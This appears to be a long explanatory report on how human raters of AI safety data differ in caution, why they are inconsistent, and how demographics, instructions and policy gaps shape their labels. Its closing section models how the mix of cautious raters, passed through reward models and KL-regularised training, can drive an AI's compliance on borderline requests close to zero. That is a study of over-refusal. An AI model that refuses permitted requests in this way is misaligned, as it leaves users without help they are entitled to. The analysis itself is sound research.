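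The same rater should rate some items again later. Without repeats, an analyst cannot easily tell a stable preference from a judgment that would change the next day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using a rater's inconsistency ratio to test whether the recorded preferences are valid.

The number of ratings each person must supply depends on which items they see. If the items' apparent harm is already known, the standard error of a caution parameter is about

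$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the rater flags item *i*. A hundred borderline items give a standard error of 0.2 logits, and 25 give 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-logit difference between two raters at the usual 5% level, each needs about 67 borderline items. With items that an average rater flags only 5% of the time, each would need about 390. Several answers about the same conversation count for less than the same number of answers about different ones, because they tend to rise and fall together.

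Dawid–Skene estimates need enough harmful items and enough harmless ones. If only 10 of a rater's 100 items are harmful and the rater flags seven of them, the true rate at which the rater flags harmful items could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, even if the other 90 items give a precise estimate of how often the rater flags harmless ones.

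## How far raters differ, and what predicts it

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item from a changing pool of raters, which is too few ratings to measure how far individuals differ. Two public datasets have crossed designs, in which the same raters rate the same items, with about a hundred raters each.

### Two datasets in which everyone rated everything

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used conversations in which testers tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. For DICES-350, one part of the dataset, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in each of the 350 conversations.

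The other dataset is PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues built from requests alone. Their raters, also in the United States, had to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each request. A high score therefore means the rater thought that helping would do harm.

| | DICES-350 | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters kept | 104 of 123 | 100 of 108 |
| Items | 350 conversations | 150 requests |
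| Material judged | The chatbot's last reply | The request, assuming that the AI helps |
| Answers | "No", "unsure" or "yes" to 16 safety questions | One score from 0 to 100 |

Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, including some who finished suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label. A rater who honestly found all 350 replies safe would also have given every conversation the same label, so raters may differ more than the cleaned data show.

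Trust-and-safety specialists labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The average DICES rater is assigned a caution parameter of zero by convention, but tolerates more risk than the specialists do.

In PluriHarms, raters agreed on the clear cases. Harm ratings averaged 92 for three plainly harmful requests and 7 for three plainly harmless ones. Raters disagreed most about requests of intermediate to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

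### Differences between individuals

Niu and colleagues' five raters, drawn at random from the DICES-350 pool, differed by up to 2.49 logits. With a gap that large, if the most cautious rater flagged an item 70% of the time, the most tolerant would flag it about 16% of the time. Two raters gave exactly the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time, depending on the pair. Most of the disagreement was between "yes" and "no", since "unsure" was never these raters' most likely answer and made up only 6% of overall ratings in the full pool.

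Five raters are too few to measure precisely how much caution varies in the pool they came from. One of the five was far more tolerant than the other four and accounts for much of the 2.49-logit range. If caution in the pool follows a bell curve, that range is compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 logits.

Homan and colleagues' model of 252 raters gives a firmer estimate. After conversion from the units in their tables, the standard deviation of raters' caution is about 1.4 logits. The same tables allow a rough division of the variance in the underlying safety judgment:

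| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between conversations | 32% |
| Differences between raters | 28% |
| Particular pairings of rater and conversation, and noise | 40% |

Ratings depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. If an average rater would flag a conversation half the time, a rater more cautious than 90% of the pool would flag it 86% of the time, and one more tolerant than 90% would flag it 14% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on any single question, because a "yes" to any one of many questions made the overall rating unsafe. The conversations were also all deliberately provocative. Ordinary traffic would vary more from item to item, so raters would account for a smaller share of the variance.

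People with similar backgrounds can differ just as widely. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten demographically similar people judged whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. One person flagged 379 comments (13%) and another flagged 1,575 (53%). All ten flagged the same 5% of comments, none flagged another 24%, and they disagreed on the remaining 71%.

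Their model estimated a threshold for each rater and sorted the raters into two clusters by which comments they saw as more racist. Five thresholds were high and five were close to zero, and each cluster contained raters of both kinds. So raters who ranked the comments similarly could still have very different thresholds. The comments were written by people, not chatbots. The raters had minimal training, so a company with detailed guidelines might see less variation.

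### Race, age and gender in the DICES ratings

In one DICES conversation, a tester proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the tester got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues, who use this example, suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

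Across all 350 conversations, Asian raters flagged 39.1%, White raters 28.7%, and Black, Latine and multiracial raters, as a combined group, 33.9%. The differences below come from a logistic regression with random intercepts for raters and conversations. A negative number means less caution, and *p* is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Comparison | Logits | Standard error | *p* |
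|---|---|---|---|
| White raters against Asian raters | −1.05 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| All other raters against Asian raters | −0.73 | 0.38 | 0.059 |
| Change for White raters on health topics | +0.68 | 0.39 | 0.076 |
| Change for other raters on political topics | +0.47 | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| Change for other raters on miscellaneous topics | +0.57 | 0.23 | 0.013 |

The top two rows apply only to conversations about gender and sex, the regression's baseline topic. For health conversations, the gap between White and Asian raters shrinks to 1.05 − 0.68, or 0.37 logits. A single figure for White raters' caution would therefore mislead a project that mostly handles medical questions.

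The evidence for these changes by topic is weak. The regression included 12 combinations of race and topic, and even if none had a real effect, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one *p*-value as low as 0.013. The gap between White and Asian raters is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.0 logits. The published measures of fit imply that the regression used a sample of 10,000 ratings instead of all 36,400.

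Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with 990 other conversations rated by people in the United States and India. In their model without interactions, South Asian raters were about 1.9 logits more cautious than White raters (95% interval 1.3 to 2.5), and East Asian raters were about 1.1 logits less cautious than White raters (0.5 to 1.7). A single "Asian" category, like the one in the table above, can therefore hide two opposite tendencies. Part of the difference between South Asian and White raters may reflect where they lived, because many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India and the model has no term for country.

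They nevertheless conclude that ratings do not clearly vary by race alone, only by race in combination with other characteristics. They base this on a larger model with interactions, whose race coefficients describe only college-educated men in the first phase of data collection. An unclear effect in that subgroup doesn't rule out an average difference across all raters.

The best-supported combined effect of race and gender was for East Asian women, who were about 1.3 logits less cautious than the separate figures for East Asian raters and for women would predict (interval 0.1 to 2.5). South Asian women appeared more cautious than expected, but that interval includes zero. Homan and colleagues also highlight Indigenous raters without a college education, whom they estimate to be 3.1 times as likely as comparable White raters to report unsafe content. However, the interval runs from 0.8 to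 15.7, and the study had only ten Indigenous raters in all.

Age had one of the clearest effects in the combined data, with the youngest group about one logit more cautious than the oldest. This pattern does not appear in DICES-350 alone, where the youngest raters were 0.12 logits less cautious than the middle group (*p* = 0.67) and the oldest were 0.08 logits more cautious than the middle group (*p* = 0.78). The age effect may depend on who else was in the pool, or on the raters in India, whom DICES-350 did not include.

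A group's apparent caution can also shift considerably when a project recruits different members of it. Phases 1 and 2 of data collection used the same 990 conversations with mostly different raters, and Black raters' caution rose by about 1.2 logits relative to White raters' between the two phases. Because the content was the same, the change must have come from who the raters were or how they worked. Homan and colleagues treat differences between phases as a possible sign that raters of colour respond more strongly to severe content, because phase 3 contained more unsafe conversations, but this cannot explain the change from phase 1 to phase 2.

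### Traits and requests in PluriHarms

Li and colleagues collected far more information about each rater: 21 psychological measures and ten demographic variables. They reduced the psychological measures to three factors, which they call weakly interpretable. They then compared how well the resulting 13 traits predicted harm scores with how well the content of the requests did.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
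|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the requests | 27.3% |

Other features being equal, requests that involved immediate, tangible danger, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime, got higher scores than those that involved psychological or social harm.

Raters who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher scores. More educated raters, men and political liberals gave lower scores. The model did not include race, the importance of religion, income or sexual orientation as predictors on their own.

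Some traits mattered more in combination. For example, political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity, and a factor combining empathy, concern about harm and fairness, and openness to ideas had more influence among people with more education.

Raters' traits also affected how much weight they gave to particular harms. White, straight and liberal raters gave more weight to harm to children, raters who considered religion important gave more weight to sexual content, and older raters gave less weight to psychological harm. These effects were tiny. The largest coefficient was 0.036, which means that when the rater's trait and the request's harm feature are both one standard deviation higher, the score rises by an extra 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point out of 100 if scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. Li and colleagues list 21 pairs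 of trait and harm out of several hundred possible, so some are probably due to chance.

The trait results as a whole may be due in large part to chance. The dataset has 15,000 scores from only 100 people, and the trait model had an intercept for each request but not for each rater. It therefore treated 150 scores from one person almost as if they came from 150 people, which makes *p*-values too small.

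By a rough calculation, 13 traits unrelated to caution would still be expected to explain about 13% of the differences between 100 raters' average scores, because that many predictors can fit a lot of noise in 100 cases. If differences between raters make up 28% of the total variance, as in Homan and colleagues' data, the unrelated traits would explain 3.7% of the total, more than the 2.3% that Li and colleagues found. Their method of selecting predictors would lower the 3.7% somewhat, and differences between raters may make up a smaller share of the variance in PluriHarms. Even so, the directions of the effects of education, gender and politics need confirmation in a new group of raters.

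### Why a small share of variance can matter

If the 2.3% is real, it matters more than it seems to, because the total variance in PluriHarms includes the difference between obviously harmless and obviously harmful requests, which no rater trait could explain.

Suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. If traits explain 2.3% of the variance, the scores they predict have a standard deviation of √0.023 × 30, or about 4.6 points. People at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted caution would then differ by about 12 points on average. Suppose also that a project treats any score above 50 as unsafe, and that each group's scores for a request have a standard deviation of 25 points.

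| Average score of the request | Flagged by the cautious group | Flagged by the tolerant group |
|---|---|---|
| 92 (clearly harmful) | 97% | 93% |
| 50 (borderline) | 59% | 41% |

The same 12 points make a difference of about 5 percentage points for the clearly harmful request and 18 for the borderline one. A majority vote among seven raters would widen the gap on the borderline request, with the cautious group labeling it unsafe 69% of the time and the tolerant group 31%. This happens because voting partly cancels random differences between raters but not a tendency they all share. A team whose members mostly share a trait could therefore produce noticeably different training labels for borderline requests, even if the trait explains very little of the variance in individual scores.

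### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The question "How harmful is this?" doesn't specify who might be harmed. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Just a strange pic*, a study of 1,000 AI-generated images and the requests that produced them. Each of the 637 raters judged about 50 images, so they did not all judge the same ones. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it themselves, and again on how harmful they thought others would find it.

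| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also differed less when judging harm to others. Black and White raters differed by 0.39 points on harm to themselves but only 0.19 on harm to others, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08. Asking about harm to others instead of harm to oneself could therefore make groups appear closer in caution, even if their values stayed the same.

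One possible explanation is that women and non-White raters saw more images depicting people like themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing 350 sexual or gender-related images. Women's two scores were still closer together than men's, by almost the same amount. Removing 200 images about race or nationality also changed the difference between White and non-White raters very little.

According to the text, raters were more consistent about harm to themselves, but the reported agreement score is higher for harm to others (0.66 against 0.57), so it is unclear which question produces more agreement.

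The raters also left 5,372 comments, which show that they responded to more than the content they were asked to judge. Some found a distorted face disturbing, while others dismissed the same kind of distortion as a technical flaw. Some judged the wording of the request as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. Harm scores tended to be higher when the comment expressed concern about care, equality or purity. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments may not represent the whole pool.

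### How well group membership stands in for individual caution

The studies only partly agree about which groups are more cautious.

| Characteristic | DICES-350 alone | Homan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | No clear difference | Slightly more cautious, but uncertain | More cautious | More cautious |
| Younger compared with older | No clear difference | More cautious | Not among the main predictors | Not reported |
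| White compared with other raters | Less cautious than Asian raters | Less cautious than South Asian raters, more than East Asian raters | No overall difference | Lowest harm scores |
| More education | Not reported | No clear link overall | Less cautious | Not reported |

No characteristic in the table has a clear effect in every study, although none of the studies found men clearly more cautious than women. The results may differ partly because the studies used different material (chatbot replies, requests and images). The details on a recruitment form would be of little reliable use in predicting how cautious a new rater will be.

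None of these studies reports how much of the variation in caution lies between groups rather than within them, but the published coefficients allow a rough estimate. In DICES-350, the differences between Asian, White and other raters account for about 5% of the variance in caution between raters, and part of that is chance. In Homan and colleagues' larger pool, race accounts for about a quarter of the variance, or about 13% if the South Asian raters are excluded. In both pools, then, at least about three-quarters of the variance is between people of the same race.

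Other demographic information explains little of the remaining variation in raters' caution. When Homan and colleagues' models include race, gender, age, education and phase of data collection, the leftover standard deviation is still 1.4 to 1.5 logits, about the same as in the model with no demographics. The comparison is imperfect because the demographic models probably left out the 44 raters who did not report their race. Still, two raters who match on all these characteristics would typically differ by about 1.6 logits, more than the gap between White and Asian raters in DICES-350.

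That gap, 1.05 logits on conversations about gender and sex, is one of the larger ones in these studies. It implies that a randomly chosen Asian rater would be more cautious than a randomly chosen White rater about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean that race did not predict which rater was more cautious. On health conversations the figure would be about 57%.

A short test would tell us far more about a rater's caution than demographic questions do. Twenty-five borderline items measure it with a standard error of about 0.4 logits, whereas a full set of demographic answers leaves an uncertainty of about 1.4 logits. In PluriHarms, too, language models predicted people's scores more accurately from each person's own earlier ratings than from the pool's averages.

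## Telling caution apart from inconsistency, misreading and vague rules

A short test can show how readily a rater flags borderline items, but not why. Suppose most raters flag 30% of a batch and four people flag 50%. One has a low threshold for flagging. Another misreads the instructions and judges the users' requests instead of the AI's answers. A third applies a rule against offensive language to a history lesson that quotes a slur, a case the rule doesn't address. The last is tired and guessing. If all four judged the same items, a Rasch model would give them the same caution parameter, because its estimate depends only on how many items a rater flagged, not which ones.

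| Cause | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Extra flags on borderline items across many topics, and the same answers on a second rating | Keep the ratings if the project wants raters' own views; give feedback or adjust if it has a policy |
| Misread task | Extra flags that share a feature the instructions exclude | Correct the instructions and collect the affected ratings again |
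| Unclear rule | Careful raters who split over one kind of item | Decide the case and write it into the policy |
| Unstable judgment | Different answers to the same item, even a clear one | Collect more ratings, or stop using that rater's |

The wrong remedy can make the data worse. Suppose a rater misunderstands the task and judges requests instead of responses. If the project mistakes this for caution and discounts all of the rater's flags, it weakens the correct flags along with the mistaken ones, and the rater makes the same mistake in the next batch.

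### Rating the same thing twice

The most direct test of unstable judgment is to show raters some items again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater contradicts themselves on 4 of 20 repeats, their estimated inconsistency rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank careful raters.

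The repeats should include clear cases, because even careful raters contradict themselves on borderline ones. A rater who has a 50% chance of flagging a borderline item each time they see it will contradict themselves on about half of the repeats. If the chance is, say, 5% for a clear item, they will do so on only about 10%.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's conversations with chatbots and their scores for how much they liked each answer. Some of its exchanges occur more than once. The PluriHarms requests include no exact repeats, but seven pairs are closely related. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

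| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rate per rater | 56% | 37% |

These rates overstate how often people changed their minds. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same answer to the same prompt. In the others, the answers differed, and the rater may have liked one more. The median of 56% seems to come from a wider search, which matched about 44,000 pairs by their prompts and probably has the same problem.

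Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven PluriHarms pairs. According to their appendix, raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. These correct distinctions make up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

The other three pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words, so they provide a cleaner test.

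| Pair | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where an investment bank's executives studied | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

One rater gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. In the app pair, individual ratings changed in both directions and the changes cancelled out in the average, so collecting more ratings would solve the problem. The reactor average fell by 15 points, so the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction, an effect that more raters would not remove. The first version mentioned ignoring alarms, which may have made the danger easier to recognise for people who know nothing about reactors.

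In the four unequal pairs, 8% of the comparisons rated the milder request as worse by more than 15 points. A high or low threshold can't explain such a reversal, since it changes how many items a rater flags but not how the rater ranks them. However, one researcher decided which request in each pair was worse, and some raters may have had reasons to disagree.

### Why people contradict themselves

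Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. They sorted the pairs into four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference to report | 25 (57%) | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
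| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

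They suggest discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, repairing the task where it produces artifacts, and using genuine preferences in training.

With only 44 pairs, the percentages are rough. The 57% has a 95% interval of about 42% to 70% even if every pair is independent, and some aren't, because the three scores for "Hello" make three pairs. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They classified a pair as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified that way.

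The table also doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because it covers only pairs in which people contradicted themselves. PRISM scores measure liking rather than harm, so the rate among safety raters could be quite different.

### Why "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores

The most important result in the paper uses another measure of consistency, which requires no repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

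$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

with random sets of the same size as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as consistency.

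Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (*r* = −0.65). When the researchers split the raters at the median, the more consistent half scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent raters shifts average ratings by this amount and flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures seem too large for the effect of filtering alone. The simulation behind the second one repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of the 150 requests scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half was drawn from, and on 11 when only the less consistent half was. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published percentage probably adds the two comparisons. Removing the less consistent half would then flip 17 requests,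 or 11%. It would also raise the average score by about 6.6 points, which is half of the 13.2-point gap between the halves.

Even 11% is a large change for what looks like routine data cleaning. A project that dropped these raters to improve quality would also change where it draws the line between safe and unsafe, probably resulting in more flags, even though nobody had decided to make the policy stricter.

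It is less clear that the raters with high ratios were unreliable. One objection is that people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary. The standard deviation can reach 50 points for a rater who averages 50, but only 30 for one who averages 90. Ghafouri and colleagues don't control for this ceiling separately, although their ratio removes part of the problem. If the ceiling shrinks all of a rater's differences equally, both variances fall by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same.

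A ceiling compresses scores in severe themes more than in mild ones. For example, a rater might score five requests in each of three severe themes at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five in a mild theme at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The ratio is 0.48 for every theme. A more cautious rater perceives the same differences but adds 30 points to each score, stopping at 100. The scores in each severe theme become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the average ratio across all four themes falls to 0.37. The more cautious rater looks more consistent only because the scale ends at 100.

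The size of this effect depends on the mix of themes. With one severe theme and one mild one, the average ratio falls only from 0.38 to 0.35. But real raters' ratios also differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 after allowing for theme, so even a modest ceiling effect could account for part of the correlation. Repeating the analysis on themes with few scores near 100 would show how much.

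A deeper problem with the measure is that requests on the same theme are not equally harmful. Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each starting request, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and chose the PluriHarms requests from across that range. Suppose one rater scores four requests about weapons at 10, 40, 70 and 95, according to how dangerous they are, and another gives 90 to anything that mentions a weapon. The first rater distinguishes better between the requests, but the second has the lower ratio, so counts as more consistent. Filtering by this ratio could therefore favor raters who react to the topic over those who weigh the details.

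Guessing could produce the same correlation. A rater who picks scores at random will have a ratio near 1 and an average harm score near 50. If attentive raters average more than 50, the guessers will have lower harm scores without being any more tolerant of risk.

Having raters score the same borderline items twice would help separate these explanations. Tolerant raters should give low scores both times, while raters who are guessing should contradict themselves. Comparing scores with a reference standard would show whether the scores of raters with high ratios track severity better or worse than those of other raters.

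Projects can't avoid this work by screening recruits, because demographic, political and psychological information explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. The variance between themes was also more than four times the variance between raters.

### Working out a rater's rules from their labels

Repeated items can't reveal a misread task, since a rater who always judges the wrong thing will be perfectly consistent. Asking raters to explain each label costs time, and people often can't report their own reasons accurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer a readable set of rules from the labels that a rater has already given. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it in four steps:

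1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads texts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of requests and AI answers, and lists the words and phrases relevant to safety.
2. Software removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. Another model marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The marks record that a text mentions drugs, for instance, but not whether the mention is harmful.
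4. For each rater, an algorithm searches for the combinations of concepts that best predict the "unsafe" labels.

For example, part of the rule set for GPT-4o's own labels classes a text as unsafe if it involves weaponry, evasion techniques, or both substances and harm. An alternative version gives each concept a weight in a logistic regression and adds up the weights.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails items, even when both came from the same family. The instructions asked for a label of "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either, so some of this disagreement may come from the missing definitions rather than from different levels of caution. Like BeaverTails, the second dataset below, WildGuardMix, contains requests and AI answers.

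| Rule sets for the five models | BeaverTails (drugs and weapons) | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predicted correctly | 71–83% | 76–80% |
| "Unsafe" labels predicted correctly | 47–78% | 48–62% |

The bottom row matters more for studying caution. On WildGuardMix, the rules left at least 38% of the items each model flagged unexplained.

The method did recover differences that the researchers had planted. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The model fitted to the first run relied on drug-related concepts, and the model fitted to the second on weapon-related ones.

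A further test checked whether the inferred rules reflect what drives a rater's labels. GPT-4o took items the rater had called unsafe and edited each one just enough to remove the concepts behind the fitted model's prediction. If those concepts mattered to the rater, the rater's label should change too. The rater and the fitted model agreed on most of the edited items, but some edits made agreement too easy. One changed an answer about sending a bomb into an answer about sending a gift, which nearly any rater would accept. Others only added a note that the text was fictional.

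### Misreadings and unclear rules in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a rule set to each of the 123 people who had rated the chatbot conversations in DICES. They added concepts for behaviour, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question, and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the safety experts' labels. Three habits produced flags on replies that the experts considered safe:

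- Some raters flagged a conversation because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply.
- Some flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some flagged replies that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The first habit is a misreading that clearer instructions should fix. The other two reveal gaps in the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject is good enough or whether a follow-up question invites more harm. Telling those raters to be less cautious would settle both questions without anyone having discussed them.

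The paper gives examples of these habits but doesn't count the raters who had them, so it is unknown how much of the apparent caution in DICES comes from misreading. The 123 raters also include the 19 whom the DICES team had dropped for poor work.

A rater who seems to follow a rule about the user's words may not have misread the task, because a cautious rater might judge a vague reply more severely after seeing what the user said. Projects can check this by including conversations in which a harmful request gets a plain refusal. A cautious rater who understands the task should pass the refusal, while someone who is judging the user will flag it.

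The method is less suited to studying tolerance. Every text starts out as safe, and concepts can only add reasons to flag it. Suppose a nurse accepts questions about drug doses in a medical setting. No rule can express that the medical setting makes a text safer. A narrower rule, such as one that flags drugs together with recreational use, might capture the same behaviour if the list contains suitable concepts. Otherwise the nurse's tolerance appears only as a missing rule, and a rule can also be missing because the nurse saw few such texts.

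This limitation affects one of Oesterling and colleagues' proposals. They found that majority votes hide some concerns of particular demographic groups, and they suggest adding those groups' distinctive rules to the majority's. The combined set would flag everything the majority's rules flag, plus whatever the added rules catch, so groups that tolerate more risk than the majority could not influence the outcome.

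### When principles conflict or don't apply

Raters who understand the task still have to decide cases that the written principles leave open. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare this freedom to the discretion judges have when they weigh legal principles against each other. They studied choices between two answers in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so they used 21 from another project, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each principle, GPT-4o judged which of the two answers followed it better, or whether neither did.

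This produces three kinds of pair. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours one answer and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different answers, and they are indifferent if none favours either. Conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs.

In one conflict, a user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. "Be helpful" favoured asking how the user wanted to persuade the friend, while "Avoid harm" favoured asking whether the user understood how belief in God might be good for the friend. The human rater chose the second reply.

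The remedy for disagreement between raters depends on how the policy's principles apply to the two responses being compared. If the principles conflict, the policy needs an order of priority. If no principle favors either response, the policy needs another rule, or the choice may not matter. If the principles all favor the same response, the disagreement may come from misreading or carelessness.

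Human raters chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.0% of such pairs when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because the raters had never received the 21 principles and Anthropic had largely let its raters follow their own intuitions about harm. A single principle is also enough to create a consensus if the other 20 favour neither answer.

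The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of HH-RLHF pairs and 6.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Some of the human "arbitrariness" may likewise be disagreement with GPT-4o.

Buyl and colleagues ranked principles by how often each one matched the human choice when it conflicted with another. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked lowest. No principle matched the human choice in every conflict. The ranking also depended on the question that raters answered. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking based on overall preference ordered 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking and 32% differently from the safety ranking.

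These rankings combine all of a dataset's raters into one, so they can't show whether one rater gives harm more weight than another. With rater IDs, an analyst could calculate how often each rater sides with "avoid harm" when it conflicts with "be helpful". That share would roughly measure how much weight the rater gives harm, if all raters judged the same conflicts.

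## How raters' caution becomes refusal and over-refusal

A rater who usually puts avoiding harm above being helpful affects only the labels they give, and developers train on thousands of labels. The finished model's behavior therefore depends on the mix of more and less cautious raters, which requests each of them judged, and how strongly training acts on the scores learned from their labels.

### From a mix of raters to one score

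Suppose answering the painkiller question adds 2 units of helpfulness and 1 unit of risk compared with refusing. Then, as in the earlier harm-weight example, tolerant raters (harm weight 1) prefer the answer 73% of the time, and cautious raters (harm weight 3) prefer it 27% of the time.

If 70% of the raters are cautious, the share of choices in favour of answering is

$$0.7 \times 0.269 + 0.3 \times 0.731 = 0.408$$

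The reward model fits a single score gap to this share, ln(0.408/0.592) or −0.37, so the refusal scores 0.37 points higher than the answer. If only 30% of the raters are cautious, the answer scores 0.37 points higher instead. Neither gap matches any rater's preferences, since the tolerant raters' choices imply a gap of +1 and the cautious raters' a gap of −1.

Taking a majority vote before training widens the gap. With five raters drawn at random from the 70% cautious pool, their majority favours answering only 33% of the time, and the learned gap nearly doubles to −0.71.

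### How training magnifies the gap

During reinforcement learning, developers usually balance an answer's score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a coefficient β. If the system can only comply or refuse, the best balance between score and penalty satisfies

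$$\ln\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = \ln\frac{P_0(\text{comply})}{P_0(\text{refuse})} + \frac{r_{\text{comply}}-r_{\text{refuse}}}{\beta}$$

where *P*₀ is the probability before training. With equal starting odds and β = 1, a gap of −0.37 leads to compliance 41% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With β = 0.5 the figure is 32%. With β = 0.1 the gap counts ten times over, and compliance falls to about 2%.

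| Cautious raters in the pool | Choices in favour of complying | Learned score gap | Compliance after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | +0.37 | 98% |
| 45% | 52% | +0.09 | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 48% | −0.09 | 28% |
| 70% | 41% | −0.37 | 2% |

Small changes in the share of cautious raters affect compliance most when that share is near half. Raising it from 45% to 55% shifts the raters' combined choices by less than five percentage points but cuts compliance from 72% to 28%.

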